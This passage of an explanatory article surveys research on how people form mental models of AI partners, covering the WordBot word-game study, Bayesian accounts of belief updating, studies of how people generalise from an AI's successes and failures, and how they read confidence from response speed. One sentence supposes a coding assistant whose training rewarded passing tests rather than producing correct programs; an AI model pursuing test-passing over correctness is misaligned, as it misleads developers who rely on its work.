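# Human mental models of AI partners, and how agents are trained to fit them

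## What a mental model of an AI partner is

A mental model of an AI partner is a person's internal representation of an AI agent, used to explain what the agent has done and predict what it will do next. The agent may be a robot, a driverless car, a game-playing program or a language model that writes code. People form these models quickly, mostly without noticing, and act on them. For example, a developer who expects a coding assistant to be right stops checking its work, and a pedestrian who expects a car to stop steps off the kerb. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study how these expectations form and when they go wrong. Engineers study how to build agents whose behaviour fits people's expectations.

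An able agent can still confuse its partner. In the word game Passcode, one player gives one-word hints about a secret word and the other tries to guess it. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues had people play it with WordBot, a program that plays well though not perfectly. One participant said of two hints, "Wait so we have 'chill' and 'hectic'. I'm confused." The words are opposites, and few human partners would offer both. Another participant said, "I thought it would only do synonyms." But WordBot gives antonyms too, and the pair makes good sense for a target such as "calm".

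### The term and its history

The idea of a mental model is much older than the AI agents researchers now apply it to. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described thinking as work with "small-scale models" of reality. Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory of "mental models" in the early 1980s. Mental models are usually defined as long-term knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world around them. They leave out what the task doesn't need, which saves effort but makes them somewhat less accurate.

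How much accuracy people give up is the subject of Donald Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a chapter in a classic volume reissued in 2014. Norman had watched people use calculators, text editors, cameras and aircraft, and he came away with six observations:

- Mental models are incomplete.
- People have a very limited ability to "run" them, that is, to step through them in the head and see what would happen.
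- They are unstable, because people forget the details of a system, especially one they have not used for some time.
- They lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices with one another.
- They are "unscientific": people keep up superstitious habits that cost little effort.
- They are parsimonious: people will take extra physical steps to spare themselves some planning.

The calculator users show several of these at once. They pressed CLEAR several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. Norman thought this was a sensible simplification, because one rule that works on every calculator is easier to remember than a separate rule for each. In his account, a mental model must be functional but need not be technically accurate. He contrasted it with a *conceptual model*, the accurate and complete representation that a designer or teacher deliberately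 creates.

Norman also saw that researchers cannot observe a mental model directly. They have to infer it from what people do and what they say about their own thinking, so any published description is a researcher's model of someone else's mental model. Behaviour is imperfect evidence because stress and workload affect it whatever the person believes, and people's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable. Asking people about their mental model can also change it. The 2022 review gives the example of asking an operator how trustworthy an AI is, which may itself make the operator more sceptical.

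### What a model of another agent contains

A mental model of an AI partner has to cover more than a model of a calculator, which covers buttons and registers, because a partner has something like aims and reacts to what the person does. *Bridging the Gap* (Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues) lists knowledge, skills, beliefs and goals as the contents of one party's model of another. Someone working with an agent benefits from knowing what it can do, what information it has, what it is trying to achieve, and how it will respond to them.

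A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. A developer may judge correctly that a coding assistant can write a parser (ability) and yet assume that it has read a file it has never opened (knowledge). The developer may also suppose that it is trying to produce a correct program when its training has rewarded it for passing tests (aims), or that it will drop an approach after one objection (response). These beliefs also affect different decisions. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports that in human teams, a partner's perceived competence mainly determines whether people delegate to it, while its perceived benevolence and integrity affect whether they share information.

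What an agent does next may also depend on what it believes about the person. A person's *second-order* beliefs are their beliefs about what the agent thinks they know or want. Ashktorab and colleagues point out that few researchers have tried to help users understand what an agent believes about them, or measured what difference that understanding makes.

### The word-guessing study

Gero and colleagues wanted to know what an accurate model of an AI agent must include, and which players come close to having one. The agent, WordBot, was a neural network. Its makers first trained it on records of human word associations, then gave it access to a database of linked everyday facts and trained it further by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning* is a trial-and-error method of finding a *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. Training shifts the agent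 towards actions that have earned more reward.

Knowing all this about WordBot turned out to be a poor guide to its play. The database held plenty about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and the cafés. WordBot's hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". So the researchers also analysed the hints it gave in actual games, and they arranged what they found under three components:

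- *Global behaviour* is how the agent acts over the long run. WordBot did not remember earlier rounds, rarely changed its hints after a wrong guess, and had no strategy for the order of its hints.
- *Knowledge distribution* is what it knows about various topics. WordBot had nothing on pop culture. Its hints were bad 35% of the time for places and 11% of the time for food.
- *Local behaviour* concerns the single hint. WordBot gave synonyms 29% of the time and antonyms 11% of the time, and it took account of a word's several senses.

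In the think-aloud stage, 11 people recruited from IBM, working alone or in pairs, played five games as the hint giver and five as the guesser while talking through their reasoning. The researchers sorted 100 remarks by theme. Eighteen, the largest group, were about unexpected moves and the distress or mistrust that followed. Sixteen were about finding a pattern in the hints, 14 about what the AI knew, and 12 about its memory or how much weight to give each hint. Only two explicitly took the agent's point of view. Players differed in how they handled a strange hint. Some kept justifying it even when they reviewed a game in which it had plainly been useless, while others blamed the agent at once and were slow to see that they might have misunderstood. People often changed their model of the agent when the game revealed the target word.

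The online stage had 89 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. They played only as guessers, for five or ten rounds with five guesses per word, and then answered a survey on how they thought WordBot worked. Gero and colleagues split them into two groups at the median number of wins.

| Statement about WordBot | Winners (mean) | Losers (mean) | p-value | What WordBot did |
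|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts hints to guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | .02 | Rarely |
| Remembers past games | 3.6 | 4.4 | .01 | Never |
| Knows pop culture | 3.7 | 4.3 | .16 | No |
| Knows places | 4.2 | 4.8 | .09 | 35% bad hints |
| Knows food and cooking | 4.4 | 4.8 | .26 | 11% bad hints |
| Gives many synonyms | 5.0 | 5.1 | .62 | 29% of hints |
| Gives many antonyms | 3.5 | 4.6 | .01 | 11% of hints |

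Players who won more often estimated the agent's abilities more accurately, while those who lost tended to believe it had memory and could adapt when it did not. That belief could lose games, because a guesser who thinks the third hint is a reply to the second guess will read a correction into it that is not there. The clearest differences between the two groups were mostly in their beliefs about how the agent responds to its partner. The survey found no reliable difference in their beliefs about what the agent knows, perhaps because five or ten rounds are too few to learn that.

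The result deserves moderate weight because it is a correlation, and winning may have improved people's models as easily as better models helped people win. Losers also gave higher ratings on all seven statements, so part of the gap could come from a tendency to agree with survey statements, although the near-identical answers on synonyms suggest that this doesn't explain all of it. With seven comparisons, p-values of .01 and .02 are only suggestive. The study also found that people who played ten rounds did not have more accurate models than people who played five, and that familiarity with coding or machine learning did not predict who won.

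### Neighbouring notions

That last finding helps distinguish a mental model from knowledge of how the software works. Teaching notes from UC Irvine, *Mental models*, distinguish functional models, which are good for everyday use, from structural models, which help when something breaks and which people seldom acquire through use alone. An engineer can have a good structural model of a neural network and still be surprised by "plant" as a hint for Paris. Some of the confusion about the term "mental model" comes from conflating it with this kind of knowledge. A National Academies text notes that writers have used the term for models held by different people (the user, the software engineer) and have been unclear about whether the model represents the task or the machine's architecture.

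*Theory of mind* is the general capacity to recognise and understand mental states, in oneself and in others. A mental model, by contrast, represents a particular thing and need not involve mental states. For example, "WordBot forgets every round" is a useful belief about a partner, but it isn't about what the partner thinks. Machine-learning researchers mostly apply "theory of mind" to a program's ability to predict people, while researchers in human-computer interaction have studied users' models of programs. Ashktorab and colleagues reserve *mutual theory of mind* for the case in which person and agent each hold an explicit model of the other, including second-order beliefs, and each can see and update the other's model.

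Team members have a *shared mental model* to the extent that they understand the task, and each other's part in it, in similar ways. They can then anticipate what a teammate needs without asking. Converse, Salas and Cannon-Bowers proposed the idea in 1993 for studying team training, and studies of human teams link this shared understanding to better performance. It is less certain that the idea extends to AI partners, because the agent must also have a model of the team, and the 2022 review concludes that inconsistent terms and poor measures still hold back the research. A person can also have a good mental model of an agent without sharing one with it, as was roughly the case for the winners at Passcode.

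### The model as a probability

We can write a person's mental model as a forecast. Let *a* be an action the agent might take and *s* the situation, which includes everything that has happened so far and what the person has just done. Let θ stand for the agent's *type*, meaning some combination of abilities, knowledge, aims and ways of responding. The person does not know the type but has a degree of belief *b*(θ) in each possibility. The forecast is then

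$$P_M(a \mid s) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, P_M(a \mid s, \theta).$$

Chen and colleagues similarly describe each partner's action in a collaboration as depending on the history of the interaction and on a hidden state, such as goals, beliefs or expertise. The agent's real behaviour is its policy, π(*a* | *s*). A mental model is accurate to the extent that *P*<sub>M</sub> is close to π, and useful if the two are close in the situations the person will actually meet.

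Suppose a Passcode player thinks their partner is one of two types. The first tries to give only synonyms but accidentally gives an antonym once in a hundred hints. The second mixes synonyms and antonyms, giving antonyms 11% of the time, as WordBot did. (The other numbers are invented.) If the player starts out 90% sure that the partner is the first type, they expect an antonym with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02. When the round ends, the player sees the target word and learns that the hint "hectic" was an antonym. By Bayes' rule, their belief that the partner is the second type rises from 0.10 to 0.011/0.020 = 0.55, and the probability they assign to an antonym on the next hint rises to about 0.065.

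The formula is a researcher's description of a forecast that people make by rougher means, consistent with Norman's remark that people have limited ability to run their models. Under the formula, if a player gives the mixing type zero probability, no number of antonyms will raise it, and each one will look like an accident or the player's own stupidity. Some of the think-aloud participants reacted roughly this way.

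### Intuitive behaviour

*Intuitive behaviour* is agent behaviour that a person's existing mental model predicts well enough to act on, without special training. In the notation above, *P*<sub>M</sub> gives the agent's actual behaviour a high enough probability for the person to respond correctly. Higher stakes require better predictions, so a pedestrian in front of a car needs a better one than a guesser in a word game. Whether behaviour is intuitive therefore depends on what a particular person expects at a particular time. Three awkward cases show the consequences of this definition.

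Human-like behaviour can be unintuitive when it comes from a robot. Veltman (2024), reporting for NPR, described a San Francisco robotaxi that signalled a left turn at an intersection and then did not make it. Its passenger said that he does this kind of thing all the time himself, but he had not expected it from a robot because "the robot should be perfect, right?" He had based his expectation on his model of robots rather than his ample experience of human drivers.

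Waymo, the company that runs these cars, has since made them drive even more like people. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that the company aims for assertiveness so that its cars blend in and are more predictable. The earlier, cautious style had drawn complaints about cars that stood for minutes behind a badly parked vehicle. Yet some passengers now compare the ride to one with an aggressive taxi driver, according to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025). Both reactions can be reasonable, since other drivers may find a car that drives like a person easier to predict, while the passenger expected a well-programmed machine.

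The opposite case is behaviour that is alien but easy to predict. A lift, for example, behaves nothing like a person, but hardly anyone has to be taught what it will do. *Ten challenges for making automation a 'team player' in joint human-agent activity* (2020), a commentary on a 2004 paper by Klein and colleagues, quotes their remark that people readily hand tasks to simple, deterministic and transparent mechanisms but are reluctant to trust complex agents to the same degree. Klein and colleagues found this ironic, because making an agent more adaptable may make it harder to predict. Similarly, in a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, summarised by Ashktorab and colleagues, people doing a simulated medical decision task formed accurate models more easily when the system was simple and free of randomness. Alien behaviour may baffle people at first, but if the rule behind it is short,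 they soon learn it and the behaviour becomes intuitive.

An agent can be intuitive and still be a bad partner, because the definition requires only that people can predict what it will do. Suppose two players repeat a game in which each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate, say three points each for mutual cooperation and one point each for mutual defection. If one player is a program that defects in every round, the person playing against it can soon predict it perfectly. The person's best reply is to defect as well, so each gets one point per round. Whether people cooperate with an agent and whether they trust it are separate questions that need their own evidence.

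### What a team agent needs besides

Designers of robots for teamwork have accordingly asked for more than predictability. An earlier paper, *How to make automated systems team players*, had named two requirements, that users can see what an agent is doing and will do next, and that they can direct it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, set out three:

- *Observability* means making the relevant aspects of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, observable to others. It includes the ability to read the signals that others give.
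- *Predictability* means that one's actions are predictable enough for others to rely on them when they consider their own. The counterpart is taking others' actions into account.
- *Directability* means being able to direct the behaviour of others and to take direction from them, whether by command or by something as slight as a warning.

Their "predictability" deliberately covers both matching what an observer expects and letting the observer infer a goal from movement. Other researchers call the second property legibility and treat it separately. The program that always defects is predictable but not directable, because nothing its partner does changes what it does. WordBot was not much more directable, since it rarely changed its hints after a wrong guess.

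All three were weak in a field study of a remote robot. Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen spent two weeks observing a science team in Pittsburgh and an engineering team in Chile, while the scientists collected data with a robot in Chile. *Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2006) reports that the scientists lacked contextual information about the robot and made errors both in commanding it and in interpreting its data. Johnson and colleagues applied their own scheme to the group's later paper, *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (2007). The scientists could not watch the robot carry out commands in the desert, which is a failure of observability. They were also puzzled about why it made certain decisions, and they had no authority over some of its actions.

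Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They ask designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability to support the particular ways the partners depend on each other.

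## How people infer an AI's abilities from past experience

Most people don't have a reliable list of what an AI can and cannot do, so they work it out from experience. They start with an expectation, watch the AI succeed or fail at a few tasks, and generalize to tasks they haven't tried. They can go wrong at any step, by starting out too optimistic, learning too slowly, or applying what they learned to tasks it doesn't fit.

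### From essays to arithmetic

Suppose a person asks an AI for ten short essays and finds nine correct. They now consider giving it a long arithmetic problem. How likely should they think it is to solve it correctly?

If the person had no idea beforehand how good the AI was, they might treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a flat prior. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, Bayes' rule then puts the chance of success on the next attempt at

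$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

For nine correct essays out of ten, the estimate is 10/12, or 0.83. This is slightly below the observed rate of 0.9 because the flat prior acts like two earlier attempts, one correct and one incorrect.

So far the person has only learned about essays. To reach arithmetic they need a further assumption about how the AI's abilities hang together. Someone who thinks the AI has one general ability will carry the 0.83 over unchanged. Someone who thinks that writing and arithmetic are separate abilities has learned nothing about arithmetic and stays at 0.5. Both have seen the same essays and reasoned correctly from them, but the first may hand over the arithmetic unchecked while the second does it by hand. A person between these extremes expects

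$$0.5 + w\,(0.83 - 0.5),$$

where *w* runs from 0 (separate abilities) to 1 (one general ability). The right value of *w* depends on the AI. The value people actually use is a question for experiments.

### Perceived ability and perceived difficulty

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured what people initially expect of an AI and how they group its abilities. In January 2023 they had 203 Mechanical Turk workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they and another player had each got right. The other player was a person for half of the participants and an AI system for the other half. Two-thirds of the participants then saw both true scores, while the rest received no feedback. For the AI, the researchers chose language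 models of the time whose accuracy on each topic roughly matched that of the human players.

Participants without feedback rated the AI an average of 3.0 points higher than themselves, out of a possible 12, and another person only 0.8 points higher. Those with feedback adjusted their ratings quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after 16 sets, they rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above a person with a similar score. For low-scoring players, the gap was about 0.2.

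To find out what lay behind these guesses, Kelly and colleagues used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that separates how able a pupil is from how hard a question is. In its basic form,

$$x_{i,j} = f(a_i - d_j),$$

where *x* is the number of questions that person *i* gets right on set *j*, *a* is the person's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the set, and *f* turns the gap between them into a score, with some random noise. A strong player on a hard set can therefore have the same expected score as a weaker player on an easier one. The researchers applied the same equation to participants' guesses about the other player:

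$$x^{o}_{i,j} = f(a^{o}_i - d^{o}_j).$$

Here *a*<sup>o</sup> is how able participant *i* thinks the other player is, and *d*<sup>o</sup> is how hard participants think the set is for that player. A single guess is not enough to estimate either quantity, but 16 guesses from each of many participants are enough to estimate both.

Kelly and colleagues also used the equation to test whether participants see a partner as having one general ability. In one version, *a*<sup>o</sup> is a single number for each participant. In another, it is four numbers, one per topic, which may or may not rise and fall together. They fitted both versions to the early guesses and used them to predict the last four. For AI partners, the four-ability version gave the actual guesses a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for random guessing. So participants formed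 separate views of the AI's abilities in different topics.

However, participants expected those abilities to be much more closely correlated in an AI than in a person. In the essay example's terms, *w* was below 1 but higher for machines than for people. What participants saw did not justify this, because the true scores of the human and AI players varied across topics in much the same way. With a low-scoring AI, for example, participants lowered their estimates on all four topics after the first round, even though they had already been underestimating it in mathematics and video games. By the last round, their estimates still varied too little across topics to match the AI's real strengths and weaknesses.

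Participants also relied on their views of their own ability more when judging other people than when judging the AI. When they thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they lowered their estimate for another person too, but hardly changed their estimate for the AI. The model that best fit their views of other people added a constant difference for each topic to their view of their own ability. The best-fitting model for the AI did not use their views of themselves, although it fit only slightly better than the alternatives. On questions about cities, participants put an accurate human partner's chance of success 16 percentage points above their own, and an equally accurate AI's 27 points above.

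These results come from one kind of task and from crowd workers who did not necessarily know much about AI. Language models have also improved a great deal since January 2023, so the same optimism about trivia might now be justified. The belief that an AI's strengths rise and fall together is harder to justify, since participants kept it while looking at scores that contradicted it. Experts may think differently. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft developers who pictured their multi-agent tools as teams of specialists, such as assistants and reviewers. But such tools do consist of several agents with different jobs, so the developers may simply have been describing the design.

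### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) estimates *w* more directly. In the study, 240 people made 7,200 choices, but the AI was simulated. The researchers scripted its answers in advance to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning problems and 90% of questions about pictures, so the results don't measure the accuracy of any actual model.

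Each participant did ten trials of all three tasks, in an order that varied between people. On every trial they chose whether to answer for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People who finished one task believing the AI to be 10 points more accurate began the next task expecting about 3 to 4 points more of it. With *w* at 0.3, the person with the nine good essays would expect a success rate of 0.6 on arithmetic. Biswas and colleagues set zero carryover as the rational benchmark because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the participants believed they were dealing with a single system. If a system does well at one task, it is reasonable to expect somewhat more of it at another, unless you know that someone has fixed the accuracies independently. People also carry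 beliefs over between different systems, where there is less reason to do so. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which bad performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones.

The experiment also tested how fast people learn within a task. By Bayes' rule, the estimate should move after each answer by

$$\Delta b_t = \frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t},$$

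where *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the ideal estimate just before that answer, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far. The remaining term, *n*<sub>0</sub>, measures how firmly the person held their starting belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier attempts. It is 2 for a flat prior, so one correct answer should raise an estimate of 0.5 by 0.5/3, to 0.67. Participants moved only about half as far as the rule required, which in this case would take them to about 0.59.

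Biswas and colleagues calculated *n*<sub>0</sub> by asking participants beforehand what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. So participants changed their beliefs less than they had predicted they would. The figure of one half is rough, because careless answers to those questions would also make people look slower to learn than they are.

People's expectations of the AI differed before it had done anything in a task. For each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation, people's initial estimates were about 8 points higher. People who scored higher on AI literacy also expected more of the AI. If people with high and low initial expectations both learn at half speed, ten trials will not remove much of the difference between them.

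### Learning where the mistakes are

Knowing which cases an AI gets wrong is often more useful than knowing its success rate. Suppose two assistants each answer 90% of sums correctly. The first fails only on sums with negative numbers, and the second fails at random. Someone who has noticed the first assistant's weakness can do those sums themselves and safely leave the rest to the assistant. With the second, they have to check every answer or accept that one in ten will be wrong.

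An AI's *error boundary* separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. According to Kelly and colleagues' summary of *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal et al., 2019), people understand systems better when they are simple and non-random, and the same is true of error boundaries. For example, people can easily learn that an AI fails on negative numbers, but they need many more examples to learn that it fails about half the time on negative numbers inside brackets, and they may never notice the pattern.

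A more accurate AI can therefore be a worse partner if people can't predict its mistakes. Kelly and colleagues cite studies in which accurate but unpredictable AI reduced a team's performance. An update that changes where the AI makes mistakes can have the same effect, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes overall.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, develop this idea for general-purpose language models. A conventional benchmark gives every model the same questions, but in ordinary use people choose what to ask, and their choice depends on what they believe about the model. When people see an AI succeed or fail at some questions, they infer where else it will succeed. Vafa and colleagues call this way of inferring the *human generalization function*. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*),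 a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to question *x*′.

They illustrate the danger with two models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both may rightly conclude that A is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that B can do any mathematics. The user would then give A only arithmetic problems and give B all three kinds. If there are equal numbers of each kind, A gets all its problems right and B gets a third of its problems wrong. Suppose a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer loses *c* points. For every three problems, one of each kind, A scores 1 and B scores 2 − *c*. B is therefore the worse choice whenever *c* is greater than 1, even though it can do everything A can and more.

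The argument as a whole has four premises:

1. People give an AI the tasks they expect it to succeed at.
2. They form those expectations by generalising in a regular way from the few answers they have seen.
3. The AI's real abilities don't follow the pattern by which people generalise, and making it more capable doesn't cure this.
4. On the tasks in question, a wrong answer costs more than a right answer is worth.

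If all four hold, a more capable AI can serve its user worse than a less capable one.

There is good evidence that people's use of an AI is linked to what they expect of it, though outside the laboratory they also have other reasons for using it. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants' odds of delegating were about five or six times as high when their belief about the AI was 100% as when it was zero. Among people with the same belief about the AI, those who felt more confident in their own ability delegated less. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. Many kept using language models they distrusted because they feared falling behind, though they changed what they delegated after a failure.

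To find out whether people generalise in a regular way, Vafa and colleagues ran a large online survey. Respondents first rated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their rating. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, people mostly did not revise their ratings, because a model's answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of its ability at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs likely to change people's minds, and concentrated on those. They collected 18,972 generalisations.

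They then tried to predict from the text of the two questions whether a person's belief would change. The best predictor was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they trained on the survey answers. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time, and GPT-4, given ten examples and no further training, 64%. This suggests that people's generalisations have a structure that a program can learn. But the 81% figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the test pairs came mostly from the extremes of BERT's ranking, where they should be easiest to tell apart. The test also measured only whether a belief changed, not by how much.

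The survey found some clear cases where Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, broke the pattern. It correctly answered an economics question about the propensity to consume, and people who saw this became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got an arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly immoral.

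For a systematic test, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their actual performance. For a single question, the score is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, *b* is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their belief reaches α/(1 + α). A user who needs to be 50% sure has an α of 1, and one who needs to be 99% sure has an α of 99. Some of the results were as follows, with higher scores meaning a better match.

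| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best for users who needed to be 50% or 90% sure and worst for those who needed to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

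The result suggests that people were no better at foreseeing a stronger model's mistakes than a weaker one's, but it doesn't show that they would have been better off with the weaker model. Vafa and colleagues divide each score by the highest value it could have reached, so GPT-4 gets no credit for having fewer wrong answers. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt that people feel about the questions a model gets wrong, which is about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. That gap is small for an estimate based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, although the scores do fall fairly steadily from the smaller models to the larger ones. The beliefs in this test were also BERT's predictions of what people would think, so the test didn't measure what happened when people chose to rely on GPT-4.

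Newer systems have since replaced all eight models. This matters most for the claim that models' real abilities don't follow the pattern people expect, since a newer model may well pass the arithmetic and morality questions that Llama-2 failed and fail elsewhere. How people generalise may change more slowly, but Vafa and colleagues expect it to change as people become familiar with the technology. Their study also showed each respondent only one answer at a time, whereas someone who has used a coding agent for months has seen thousands. The assumption that wrong answers do more harm than right answers do good is plausible for medical advice but less so for a list of possible titles.

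### Mistakes on easy tasks

When BERT predicted people's reactions, it gave a higher probability that they would change their beliefs after a wrong answer (0.46 on average) than after a right one (0.32). One of its predictions suggests a reason: a correct answer to a simple question about colours would not raise people's opinion of a model's ability in chemistry, but a wrong answer would make them start to doubt it.

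*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it would be for a person. They therefore treat a failure on a task that people find easy, or a success on one that people find hard, as especially informative about the AI's overall performance. In the paper's laboratory experiments, this distorted people's beliefs in predictable ways and could lead them to make poor decisions about whether to adopt an AI.

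When a person gets something simple wrong, it is usually sound to infer that they are less competent overall. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a competent accountant gets a simple sum right 99% of the time and an incompetent one 60% of the time. A wrong answer is then 40 times as likely from the incompetent accountant (40% against 1%), so someone who began with even odds should now put the chance that the accountant is competent at about 2%. For an AI, simple sums might be a poor guide to overall competence. If a good system gets them right 90% of the time and a bad one 80%, a wrong answer is only twice as likely from the bad system, and the chance that the system is good should fall from 50% to 33%. A person who applies the 40-to-1 ratio to the AI will stop using a system that may be good at the work they need.

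Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Potential users reacted strongly to answers that were less like what a person would have said. They trusted the AI less and were less inclined to use it again, even though these answers were no more informative about its quality than others. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that making an AI seem human can therefore backfire, because it encourages people to expect the AI to have the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as a person.

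This is hard to reconcile with the trivia experiment, where people's views of the AI seemed to have little to do with their own scores. But Kelly and colleagues tested whether participants used their own performance on a set of 12 questions to estimate the AI's. People could ignore how they had just done and still have a general sense that some tasks are easy for anyone.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect on behaviour than this explanation implies. In the experiment, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Half the participants saw the failures on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw them on the most complex.

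Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best bid equals the expected reward, so a person who expects to succeed 60% of the time should bid 30 cents.

People who had seen more failures bid less, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they had expected the observed success rate to continue, their bids would have fallen from 45 cents to 25. The small drop fits the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence of slow learning because participants had to write their own descriptions, and some may have bid low because they doubted their skill at writing them or were being cautious.

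Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made a difference of only about one cent, which could well be chance (p = .16). Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of around five cents, so there may still be a smaller one. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, people's answers fell further after failures on easy diagrams (p = .036). People who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five failures if the failures had been on easy diagrams, but this finding came from exploring the data afterwards and needs a fresh test.

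Anthis and colleagues explain the weak result by distinguishing two factors that affect how people react to an AI with uneven abilities. *Alignment* is how well its pattern of successes matches what the user expected, and *clarity* is how certain the user is about what the pattern is. A calculator multiplies far better than any person and can't hold a conversation, but this doesn't bother people because they know it. In the experiment, a tool that failed on the simplest diagrams but handled the complex ones had an odd but obvious pattern. Participants could treat the failures as specific to simple diagrams, so they had less reason to think the tool was bad in general. This would also explain why Dreyfuss and Raux found larger effects, if the people in their experiments had no such pattern to rely on. Anthis and colleagues propose to test the idea by making the pattern of errors harder to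 notice.

### Reading confidence from speed

People often cannot tell whether an AI's answer is right, so they look for other signs of how far to believe it. When they judge other people's answers, one sign they use is hesitation. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments on whether people judge machines the same way.

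In the first experiment, 113 participants watched another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the agent had seemed, from 0 to 100. The agent was supposedly sometimes another person and sometimes a robot, but the researchers generated the behaviour of both in the same way, from the records of one earlier human player, so the two were equally accurate and fast.

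Participants rated the agent as more confident when it answered quickly, when it was right, and when the pattern was easier to see. These cues are sensible, because people are more confident in such cases. But participants also rated the robot as more confident than the person for the same behaviour, with average ratings of 54 and 46. A fast answer raised the robot's rating more than the person's.

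The difference persisted when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and when they replaced the images with questions about which of two countries had more people. In an experiment on advice, participants were more willing to change their answer when a computer disagreed with them than when a person did. When participants had to name the emotion on a face, the difference between human and machine was no longer reliable, perhaps because people don't expect computers to be good at that.

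The last experiment tested whether expectations of accuracy were the cause. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, with feedback after each choice. The researchers then made both algorithms 65% accurate and stopped giving feedback. Participants still rated the algorithm that had done better earlier as more confident. An AI's past successes therefore affect how people interpret its later behaviour, as well as what they expect it to do. People who expect an AI to be right will also tend to see it as confident, and may take that as another reason to believe it.

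Speed is also a less dependable sign of certainty in a machine than in a person. In several of these experiments, the computer's response times were random, averaging a quarter of a second, and unrelated to how hard the choice was. The time a chatbot takes to finish its answer depends partly on how long the answer is and how busy the servers are. People might reasonably take a colleague's quick reply as a sign of certainty, but a chatbot's reply may be quick only because it is short.

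## Whether people cooperate when they expect an AI to cooperate

How a person treats an AI depends on more than what they predict it will do. A driver who knows that a robotaxi will always give way can let it go first or cut in front of it every time. Depending on the situation, expecting a partner to cooperate can be a good reason to cooperate too or a reason to take advantage of them.

### When expecting cooperation is a reason to cooperate

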